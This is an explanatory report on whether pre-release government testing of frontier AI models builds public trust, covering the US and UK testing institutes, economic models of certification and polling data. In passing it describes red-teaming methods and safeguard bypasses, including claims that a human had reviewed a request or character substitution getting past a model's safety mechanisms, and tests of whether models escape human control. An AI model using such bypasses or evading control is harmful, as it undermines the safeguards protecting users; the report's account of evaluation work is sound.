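# Can government testing before release build public trust in AI products, and how do AI companies earn trust?

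## What pre-release government evaluation is, and why it might build trust

In pre-release evaluation, someone outside the company that built an artificial intelligence (AI) model tests it before the company releases it to the public. The United States and Britain both have government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable models of their time, in this way. The American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was later called CAISI. The British body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Both rely on companies to volunteer. By May 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to American testing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward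 safety*.

Supporters of pre-release government testing hope it will catch dangers before a model reaches users. Many also expect it to make the public more willing to trust AI products. They argue that an independent body's approval would reassure users, and that rival companies would then feel pressure to seek the same approval.

### What the evaluators receive, look for and produce

Testers need more than an ordinary customer's account. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute lists what its testers want from a company: the version that will go on sale, a "helpful only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch other safeguards on and off and to train the model further on their own examples. They also want regular meetings with the engineers who know the model best, and the results of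 the company's own tests.

Evaluators test models without safeguards to see what a criminal would get after bypassing them. If the model only refuses, the tester learns just that the safeguards held that day against that tester. In its early work, the AI Safety Institute (2024) found that basic prompting broke chatbots' safeguards immediately and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. In the United States, developers also "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a May 2026 announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

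The time available limits what testers can find. AISI has three tiers of tests. Automated tests take one to two weeks from start to report, closer manual testing takes another week or two, and the deepest studies can take several weeks. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which American developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release, as the law firm Skadden explained in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). AISI's three tiers could take longer than 30 days if run one after another.

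Both bodies concentrate on severe harms. The British testers check whether a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons or break into computers, whether it can act on its own in ways that escape human control, and how well its safeguards hold. CAISSI's remit emphasizes "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

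Testers choose a method based on what they want to learn. Automated tests give the model large sets of questions and grade its answers. In red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model. Agent tests give the model software tools and a long task, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a target computer. Uplift studies, the most laborious method, compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only an internet search. This comparison matters because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what a search engine would return.

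Most of this testing is not closely related to the worries of a person who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax return. A model could pass every weapons test and still give bad medical advice. AISI does, however, have a team that studies effects on users, including whether AI advice is safe.

An evaluation can end in a private report to the developer, a published report, or a permit to release the model. Neither the UK nor the US government issues permits, and the result is usually a private report. The UK's AISI gives feedback to the company and publishes only a selection of its results, since the rest may contain trade secrets or material useful to attackers. CAISI, its US counterpart, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models the public had never seen. AISI has also published a general report on frontier models. When announcing it, the UK government said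 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (one general method of getting round a model's safety rules) had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. These findings are useful for understanding the field but would be little help to someone choosing between two chatbots.

### Testing, certification and approval

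People often use "testing", "certification" and "approval" as if they meant the same thing. Testing produces a measurement. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or company meets a stated standard, and a label, or seal, shows this to users. Approval is an outside body's decision that a product may be released or that it meets a standard. For a car, a laboratory might measure the stopping distance, a certifier might state that the brakes meet the standard, and a regulator might then allow the maker to sell the car.

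The American and British bodies test AI models but do not certify or approve them. Britain's AI Safety Institute stated in February 2024 that its goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'", that it is not a regulator, and that it is not responsible for companies' release decisions. Nine months later, its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. CAISI's official description of its work lists voluntary agreements, evaluations, guidelines and help with voluntary standards, but no power to certify anything. The June 2026 order, as quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new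 AI models.

So the claim that government approval builds trust is about something that neither government offers. At present, users could know only that a test took place and sometimes part of what the testers found.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the grounds of trust

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a product or company without being able to check it. Trustworthiness is whether the product or company deserves that reliance. Users may trust a product that does not deserve it or distrust one that does, and government testing could change either trust or trustworthiness without changing the other.

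Testing can make a model more trustworthy without changing how much users trust it, if testers find a hole in its safeguards, the company fixes it, and nobody outside hears of it. Something close to this has happened. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Anthropic's work with the American centre showed that a user could get past safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in it, and Anthropic then patched the weaknesses. SecureWorld also warned that a stamp of approval with no real findings behind it creates only the appearance of oversight. If users believed such a stamp, they would trust the product more even though it hadn't improved, which is arguably worse than having no stamp.

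The standard account of why people trust comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party, and based it on the party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the matter at hand. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond the wish for profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, and it includes honesty and keeping one's word.

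A government test gives more evidence of a company's ability and integrity than of its benevolence. It can help show whether the company is able to build safeguards that hold. It can also support a belief in the company's integrity if the testers check the company's claims about its model and find them true. It shows very little about benevolence, because a company with no goodwill towards its users might still submit to testing for commercial reasons. A user who thinks that AI companies are competent but greedy has no strong reason to change that view after a successful hacking test.

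Users who rely on an evaluator's findings have to trust it on the same three grounds, believing it competent, well disposed towards them and honest. Supporters of government testing have mostly argued for the evaluator's competence and honesty. Microsoft has stressed expertise in national security that only governments hold. AISI has stressed independence, arguing that an outside tester removes "real or perceived conflicts or biases" and so supports public confidence.

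### Who has made the argument

One of the earliest clear calls for outside approval of AI models came at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT appeared. In written testimony reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that companies should have their models tested before release, by outsiders as well as their own staff, and should publish the results. He wanted the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a capability threshold, to make companies comply. At the hearing he also proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked for a safety review before wide release, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's.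 Six days after the hearing, OpenAI called for an international authority with power to inspect systems and require audits, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Altman argued for licensing on safety grounds. Others at the hearing made the link to trust and competition. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, suggested scorecards and nutrition labels "to encourage competition based on safety and trustworthiness", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Christina Montgomery of IBM, who wanted to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, wrote that if businesses behave irresponsibly, customers "will vote with their wallets".

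In November 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said, "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption," and that adoption would in turn lead to more innovation, TIME reported. A speech on the U.S. Department of Commerce website made the same case for the US institute, and added that its work would avoid the risk of overly burdensome regulation. This argument leaves out a step, since safety does not obviously build trust if nobody can see it.

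Microsoft gave the fullest corporate version of this argument in May 2026, when it signed testing agreements with both governments. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company wrote that "ongoing, rigorous testing is essential to building trust and confidence" in advanced AI, and compared the work to checking airbags, seatbelts and brakes. It argued that governments had to take part because testing for national security threats draws on knowledge that companies lack. Microsoft promised to apply the lessons to its products and share what it learns, but it did not promise to publish each model's results or to hold back a model that did badly.

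Between 2023 and 2026, the companies' argument for testing dropped the licence. Altman had proposed published results and a licence that an agency could refuse, while Microsoft credited the testing itself with building trust. Some people outside the companies want the stronger version back. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments are a start but that real safety needs enforceable standards and independent oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies choose. "Entirely" leaves out the government tests, though users who cannot read those tests might not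 notice the omission.

### The claim as a chain of six links

Together, these arguments depend on six steps. Approval would reassure users only if the first four hold, and it would put pressure on rivals only if all six hold.

1. *Users cannot judge the product for themselves.* Anyone can see whether a chatbot writes a decent letter. Hardly anyone can see whether it would help a stranger to attack a hospital's computers, and economists call a trait of this kind hidden quality. The main doubt is that people who use a product every day and like it may not feel that they need anyone else's verdict.

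2. *An independent body can judge it.* AISI itself doubted this in its first year, when it called the science "too nascent" for certification. Its testers could not be sure that they had drawn out everything a model can do, so a reassuring result might mean only that they had not looked hard enough.

3. *Users learn of the verdict.* Here the doubt is that there is usually nothing for them to learn. Much of the British work stays confidential. The White House completed its framework for voluntary testing in August 2026, and more than a month later it had still not released the document, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

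4. *Users believe the verdict.* They may suspect the evaluator of bending towards the companies it depends on for access, or towards the politicians it answers to. SecureWorld pointed out in May 2026 that the American centre had no permanent legal standing and had just lost a director after four days in the post.

5. *Users change what they use.* A person can believe a verdict and still choose by price, quality or habit, or use whatever an employer has bought. Business customers look like the better prospect. In PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026), the trade publication suggested that banks and other regulated firms might come to treat the voluntary American test as a "seal of inspection". That was a forecast, and PYMNTS noted that the government had not yet released the test's metrics or its rules on disclosure.

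6. *Rivals then seek the same verdict.* The doubt is that companies may join for reasons that have nothing to do with users. Ronald Lewis of the software security firm Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part "signals responsibility and cooperation with government" and also stimulates demand for security products. The five American developers all signed up to a scheme that gives users no verdict on a model's safety, so the wish to match a rival's seal cannot be what brought them in.

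## When an approval should be believed, and when rivals follow

Economists usually trace the study of hidden quality to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), a paper about used cars. Akerlof argued that a nearly new car sells for much less than a new one because its owner has learned whether it is good or a "lemon", while buyers have not. Buyers therefore offer one price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, and buyers then offer even less.

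Akerlof gave an example in which this process destroys the market. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so both sides could gain from every sale. But at any price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

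This could happen with AI products. In an invented example, half of the products are safe and half are unsafe. A safe product is worth 10 to a user and costs 7 to make, while an unsafe one is worth 2 and costs 1. Users who cannot tell them apart will pay the average value, 6. Makers of safe products would lose 1 on every sale, so they leave the market. Once users realize that only unsafe products remain, they pay no more than 2. Each safe product that disappears would have created a gain of 3 for its user and maker to share.

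Real AI companies are unlikely to shut down for this reason. A company in this position would more probably stay in business and cut the safety work that users cannot see, and users would be no better off.

Makers of safe products might try to set themselves apart by publishing proof of their quality. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field, Dranove and Jin (2010) describe the classic theory that this can solve the problem without government. The best firm publishes its quality to stand out. The second-best firm then has to publish too, or buyers will take it for something worse, and so on until only the worst firm stays silent. But the theory works only if proof costs nothing and buyers notice silence and assume the worst. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants usually didn't show customers their hygiene reports until the law made them. Cigarette makers have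 another reason to stay silent, because even the maker of a less harmful brand could lose sales if disclosure put people off smoking. An AI company might likewise hesitate to advertise that its model is less likely than others to help someone build a weapon.

### What users can learn from a pass

Suppose an outside body tests products for free. Every safe product passes, and so does a share *q* of the unsafe ones. A product that passes is then worth (10 + 2*q*)/(1 + *q*) on average. Makers of safe products stay only if this is at least 7, so 10 + 2*q* must be at least 7 + 7*q*, and *q* can be at most 0.6.

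| Share of unsafe products that pass (*q*) | Share of all products that pass | Chance that a passed product is safe | Worth of a passed product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 10.00 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 83% | 8.67 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 62.5% | 7.00 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 53% | 6.21 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 6.00 |

A test that lets through more than half of the unsafe products can therefore still rescue this market, provided enough products were safe to begin with. If only one in five were safe, the test could let through at most 15% of the unsafe ones (*q* ≤ 0.15).

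Users learn almost nothing from a test that nearly every product passes. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the chance that a passed product is safe: the share of products that are safe, multiplied by the chance that a safe product passes, divided by the share of all products that pass. The chance that a safe product passes cannot exceed 1, so a pass cannot raise the chance of safety above the share of safe products divided by the pass rate. If 95% of products pass, a user who thought a product 50% likely to be safe should think it at most 53% likely after it passes, and a user who started at 90% can reach only about 95%.

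They would learn much more from a published failure, since only unsafe products fail in this example. But the British and American testers issue no verdict, so a company can truthfully call any model it submitted "government tested", whatever the testers found. For users, the phrase works like a test with *q* equal to 1. Taking part could still be a costly signal, an act that shows good intent because a firm without good intent would not find it worth doing. This works only if makers of unsafe products stay away for fear of exposure, and confidential results remove most of that fear.

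A lenient test also appeals most to makers of unsafe products, a problem economists call adverse selection. When *q* is 0.6, a passed product sells for 7 and a safe maker only breaks even. An unsafe maker, whose product costs 1 to make, earns 6 if it passes, compared with 1 if it sells without the mark.

### Why a tester might be lenient

So far the example has treated *q* as fixed and known to users. In practice the tester decides how strict to be, and it often depends on fees from the companies it checks.

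Suppose there are 50 safe and 50 unsafe products, and the tester charges a fee for each pass. If users believe that only safe products pass, they will pay 10 for one, and the tester can charge up to 3 before safe makers drop out. A strict tester collects 150. A tester that secretly passes everything collects 300, and users pay 10 for products worth 6 on average. In this example, payment by sellers does harm when leniency is hidden, because a tester known to be lenient earns less than a strict one. If everyone knows that 30% of unsafe products pass (*q* = 0.3), a passed product is worth about 8.15, safe makers will pay a fee of no more than 1.15, and the tester collects only 75.

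The theories that Dranove and Jin review are consistent with this. A certifier may report accurately for years and then exploit its reputation by misreporting for profit, because outsiders take a long time to tell honest error from manipulation. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and those agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors accept ratings without question.

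Even an honest certifier may profit most by revealing little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier with no competitors that chooses what to tell buyers. In a class of markets, its most profitable policy is to reveal only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. In practice, Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier, and others that give pass/fail labels typically keep the exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*.

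Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Dranove and Jin are less hopeful, because competition lets sellers shop around. If three unbiased certifiers each make random errors and a company publishes only its best result, the published results will be too favourable. Garages that test car emissions may pass failing cars if a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. Many local motor vehicle departments in the United States therefore test the inspectors anonymously, though Dranove and Jin observe that someone then has to check the departments. Making certifiers declare their conflicts of interest can also backfire, because consumers do not discount their advice enough and the certifiers may feel free to exaggerate.

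Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification does more for market transparency when sellers pay for it than when buyers do, partly because buyers grow suspicious of a seller with no certificate. A less strict or less precise test can also be more informative. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, found that a regulator who only wanted to inform the market would prefer a less precise test than a profit-seeking certifier would, because more sellers would take it and buyers could draw conclusions about those that didn't.

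Those conclusions may be unfair to sellers that had no chance to take the test. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim showed that certification can make the market for uncertified goods collapse, and that most of the harm they found comes from such market effects rather than the cost of certifying. Small AI developers could be judged unfairly in this way if a government had time to test only the largest companies.

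### Users who can tell a good regulator from a bad one

Government testers do not depend on fees for each product they approve, but they can still cut corners. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), a group that includes The Anh Han of Teesside University, studied when they would in *Trust AI Regulation?*. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better instead of working out the best move. In their model, users choose whether to trust and use AI, developers choose whether to make it safe, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules.

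In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce anything. Enforcement costs money, so regulators that skimp on it always do better, and the others copy them. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, however severe the official penalty is. Users keep using unsafe AI if it still does them more good than harm, and stop if it doesn't.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the government rewarded regulators for catching unsafe developers. This helped only when unsafe AI wasn't too harmful, and it could produce a cycle in which regulators enforced the rules, developers complied, regulators stopped enforcing because they had nobody to catch, and unsafe products returned.

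In the other case, users could see the regulators' record and trusted AI only if that record was good, so regulators who failed to enforce the rules properly lost their funding. In the main example, a regulator received 4 when users adopted AI and paid 0.5 to enforce the rules, which left it 3.5 better off. Trust and safe development took hold, even where unsafe AI would have harmed users. When enforcement cost 5, more than the 4 the regulator could receive, safe development no longer took hold.

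That last result is a problem for frontier AI because testing it is expensive. Alalawi and colleagues note that testers need costly computing power and compete with AI companies for expert staff. They recommend public investment in government testing, and information that helps users see which regulators' methods are reliable.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group, defines trust as checking less often. Users deal with a developer repeatedly and can pay to check whether its product is safe. The model settles into one of three outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that most people use, or safe AI that most people use. Bashir and colleagues conclude that the safe outcome requires penalties larger than the extra cost of safety, and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally.

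Some of their simulations suggest that a low cost of checking can matter more than penalties. In one set, developers made safe products when checking cost users little, even though the penalty was only 0.1 and safety cost an extra 0.5. A user who checks and then stops buying gives a careless developer one sale instead of ten, so that developer earns an average of 0.39 per round, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. When a check cost 0.5, safe and unsafe periods alternated. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and adoption collapsed.

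A government test could help in the same way by making a model easier to check. Users can read a published result instead of testing the model themselves, but a confidential result saves them no work.

The results of these models depend on their assumptions, some of which are generous. In the version that works, users know the regulators' record, but many chatbot users may never have heard of the American or British testing bodies. Users in that version also cannot choose between rival AI products. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers, which might help users learn what they need to know.

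### When a rival has to follow

Even if users believe an approval, rivals will seek it only if enough buyers insist on it. Suppose two similar firms share 100 units of demand, and each unit is worth 1 in profit. Testing with the outside body costs a firm 10. If both firms test their products, or both skip the test, each sells 50 units. If only one tests, it wins the share *s* of buyers who insist on approval, and its rival, which gets to market faster, wins the rest.

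| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | 40 | 100*s* − 10 |
| **Firm skips** | 100(1 − *s*) | 50 |

If the rival skips testing, a firm gains by testing when 100*s* − 10 is at least 50. If the rival tests, testing pays when 40 is at least 100(1 − *s*). Both conditions require *s* to be at least 0.6, so neither firm tests below that figure and both test above it. When both test, each earns 40 instead of the 50 it would earn if neither did. Both firms therefore have reason to hope that buyers never start to insist on testing, even if each would choose to test once buyers did.

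A single large buyer can lead both firms to test. Suppose a government buys 25 of the 100 units, and buyers who insist on approval buy 40 of the other 75. While the government doesn't insist, *s* is 0.4 and neither firm tests. If it starts insisting, *s* rises to 0.65 and both firms test. The buyers of the remaining 35 units then get tested products too, even though they don't insist on approval.

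The threshold of 0.6 assumes that the firms are the same size, total demand is fixed, and a firm that tests always passes. The assumption about speed matters most, because the example gives the faster rival every buyer who doesn't insist on approval, which is extreme. If those buyers split evenly between the firms, testing would pay once *s* reached 0.2. A test that takes two weeks would therefore spread much more easily than one that holds up a release for months. If testing cost 30 instead of 10, the original threshold would rise to 0.8.

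The example also assumes that buyers who want approval will buy an untested product if no approved one is available. If they refused to, a firm would gain by being the first to test once *s* reached 0.4, but its rival would still not follow until *s* reached 0.6. Between those figures, one firm would serve the buyers who want approval and the other would serve everyone else. A company can therefore profit from an approval without putting enough pressure on its rival to seek one.

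### Private checkers or government testers

Two papers from 2026 argue that private bodies should do much of the checking. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) starts from Akerlof's argument. It says that a company that pays for safety teams and outside testing cannot charge more for its product, because careless companies make the same claims. A company that publishes its model's weaknesses also gives material to competitors, regulators and people who might sue, a risk that a rival avoids by saying little.

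Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification in several tiers. Certifiers would examine products in real use, and for the higher tiers they would want evidence that a product does good as well as avoiding harm. None of the ten existing standards and schemes the researchers reviewed required evidence of benefit. The researchers rated only one, the Swiss-developed Digital Trust Label, as strong at giving buyers a usable signal.

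Their main reason for not leaving this to government is that the market may have moved on to the next generation of systems by the time a law is in place. They accept that law has democratic authority and enforcement powers that certifiers lack, so they want certification to add to regulation rather than replace it. Connecticut has tried to combine the two. A law signed there in June 2026 creates a pilot programme in which independent organizations check whether AI systems meet goals that the state has set.

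The lowest tier looks weak. It would keep costs down by relying on evidence that many responsible companies already produce. But if nearly every company could reach it, users would learn as little from the certificate as from a test that 95% of products pass. Users would learn more from the higher tiers, though Papakonstantinou and colleagues admit that the measures of benefit these tiers need are still immature.

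In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want private auditors to examine whole companies, with access to confidential records and staff as well as models. The audits would cover misuse, security, mistakes that harm users, and problems such as addiction to AI. That scope is closer to ordinary users' worries than that of most government testing. They describe four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

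They say that using private auditors would avoid "relying entirely on governments" for technical expertise, capacity and agility. Several of them work for organizations that test AI or other products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so their employers might gain from the plan. Their argument about capacity does fit Alalawi and colleagues' model, in which regulation fails if it costs the regulator too much.

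Alalawi and colleagues also warn that private audit firms have their own profits to pursue, even if governments may save money by handing enforcement to them. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards subject to government approval, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would address hidden leniency better than a general demand for independence, because it would be responsible for finding lenient auditors and able to punish them.

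In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) prefer outside checkers to internal ones because internal ones have conflicts of interest. But they report that AI audits have rarely held organizations accountable for their systems, partly because auditors focus on a model's outputs and overlook how the organization around it works. Auditing whole companies, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, would address part of this problem.

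Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don’t Trust the Process*, criticize cryptographic and statistical methods of verifying companies' claims without full access to their systems. They argue that dishonest developers can exploit loopholes in these methods, which people then trust too much. Their criticism is relevant to the top two levels of auditing, though it isn't aimed at either proposal. Those levels depend on technical methods that nobody has yet developed.

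Both proposals would also fail if buyers didn't care about approvals. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that many buyers choose by price, convenience, speed or brand. They want purchasing rules, insurers and investors to take certificates into account. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI. In the two-firm example, a government that required audits could raise *s* above 0.6. Officials would have to decide which private approvals to accept, so they would still need the expertise to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

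## Whom people trust to make and to check AI

Companies will follow their rivals into testing only if enough buyers insist on it. Buyers have reason to insist only if they doubt the companies and trust whoever checks them. Pollsters have measured both attitudes many times since 2025, mostly in the United States. Most Americans doubt AI companies and want outsiders to test the companies' models. But most also doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, which is a problem for a plan that relies on government testers.

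### Confidence in AI companies

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey, compared the views of ordinary Americans with those of AI experts. According to the technology site eWeek, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts had "not too much or no confidence" in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Since most of the experts shared the public's doubts, a lack of knowledge about AI can't alone explain them.

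Those public answers date from 2024. Pew asked again in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same share, 59%, lacked confidence in the companies. But that share had fallen from 60% to 53% among Republicans and risen from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

Pew's question covers every American company that develops or uses AI, so some respondents may have had their bank or employer in mind. In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 people aged 16 and over a narrower question for Anthropic (2026). It found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The result helps Anthropic's case for mandatory independent testing, but an AI company has no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies.

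Some of this distrust is about motives. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, included a question on the regulations AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Of those who answered, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought mainly to protect the public. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, the 43% doubt the companies' benevolence, which is the quality a government test gives the least evidence about.

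In the same poll, 37% said that AI companies do more harm than good, and 27% said they do more good than harm. Drug companies did slightly better, with 31% saying they do more harm and 35% more good. Drugs need official approval before sale, which may have helped, but only about a third of Americans think well of the companies that make them.

### What people are afraid of

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In Pew's February survey, almost the same share, 63%, said AI was developing too fast, even though 16% chose "not sure".

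Government testers mainly check whether AI can help people with weapons and hacking, and people worry about these when a pollster names them. In Verasight's poll, 51% were very concerned about large AI cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids or other critical infrastructure, and 48% about biological or chemical weapons. But when a YouGov poll for Anthropic showed people a list of 20 possible harms, the most common worries were job loss (64%), people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%).

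Many people also worry about privacy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years. A good result in a bioweapons test would not address worries about privacy or jobs.

### Confidence in government

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI is even lower. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in it, up from 62% in 2024. The share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, most likely because a Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys.

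Fox News found in early 2026 that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. Trust may well have risen in one party and fallen in the other over that time. If so, many of the people who trust a government approval could stop trusting it after an election, even if the same scientists kept running the same tests.

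People who doubt the government still want it to act. Annenberg found that 68% of adults thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it had done too much. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, although 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. People can want the government to regulate AI without trusting it to do so well, so support for government testing is poor evidence that they would believe the results.

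### Who should do the testing

The poll closest to the subject is Gallup's with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in technology. It ran from 25 April to 5 May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported that 72% of adults wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release. Fewer wanted the government (48%) or each company (37%) to run them.

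This is the main support for the idea that Americans prefer independent experts to government testers. The three figures total 157%, so respondents could choose more than one tester. Many who chose independent experts must also have accepted the government or the companies. "Independent experts" is also a flattering description. It could cover a university laboratory, a private auditor paid by the company it checks, or the staff of Britain's AISI, who stress their own independence.

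Three other polls, by Anthropic, Verasight and Fathom, asked about trust rather than testing. Fathom (2025), an AI policy organization, surveyed 2,036 people in August and September 2025.

| Poll | Question | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, spring 2025 | Who should run safety tests | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom, late summer 2025 | Trust on AI governance | – | 35% | 50% |
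| Anthropic, late 2025 | Trust to make decisions about AI | 43% | 20% | 15% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Trust more to judge a model's safety | – | 30% | 14% |

Independent experts come first in both polls that list them. It is less certain whether people trust the government or companies more. Fathom found more trust in "tech companies" than in the federal government, while the other three polls put the government ahead. The phrase "tech companies" may matter, since it brings to mind makers of phones and search engines as well as makers of AI models. Verasight, by contrast, asked people to choose between the government and one named company, Anthropic, during a public dispute between the two over a new model (*What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026).

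Two further polls put scientists at or near the top. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (June 2026) reported that people trusted scientists but not chief executives. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine its development. International scientific organizations came first, national regulators second, independent scientific organizations third and the technology companies fourth. The regulators' place between the two kinds of scientific organization suggests that people don't draw a sharp line between scientists and the state.

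Most likely voters prefer government oversight of AI when the only alternative is the companies. *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, ran on 10 and 11 June 2026. In the survey, 62% preferred safety standards that the government sets and checks, while 24% preferred standards that companies set and check themselves. Similarly, 65% preferred required government review before release, and 22% preferred voluntary review. None of the choices included independent experts, so these results are consistent with Gallup's.

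The same poll described the existing American arrangement, in which companies let government experts test their models for national security risks, and gave an argument on each side. It then asked, "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" In response, 59% supported testing, 23% opposed it and 18% were unsure. More Republicans than Democrats supported it (65% to 56%). This may be partly because the description emphasised national security, and partly because a Republican president's officials would run the tests. But more Democrats than Republicans (70% to 62%) said review should be required.

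Verasight's results suggest that people want to know what a test found as well as that it took place. Requiring companies to publish their safety-test results had 89% support, the same as requiring an independent review before release. Voluntary tests with mostly private results do not fully meet either wish.

### Would testing raise trust?

These polls show support for testing, but they don't measure whether a test would make people trust a product more. In the closest question, from Anthropic's survey, respondents chose up to three things that would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. Legal liability for harm came first (47%), followed by putting safety before growth (44%), while 29% chose independent watchdogs "with real power". People may care more about what happens to a company after it does harm than about who checked its model beforehand.

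Gallup's trend is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In 2025, 31% of adults trusted AI fully or somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that trust in AI was still low and largely unchanged in a follow-up survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026. By then, all five American developers named earlier had agreed to government testing, but the last agreements were only weeks old and most people had probably never heard of them.

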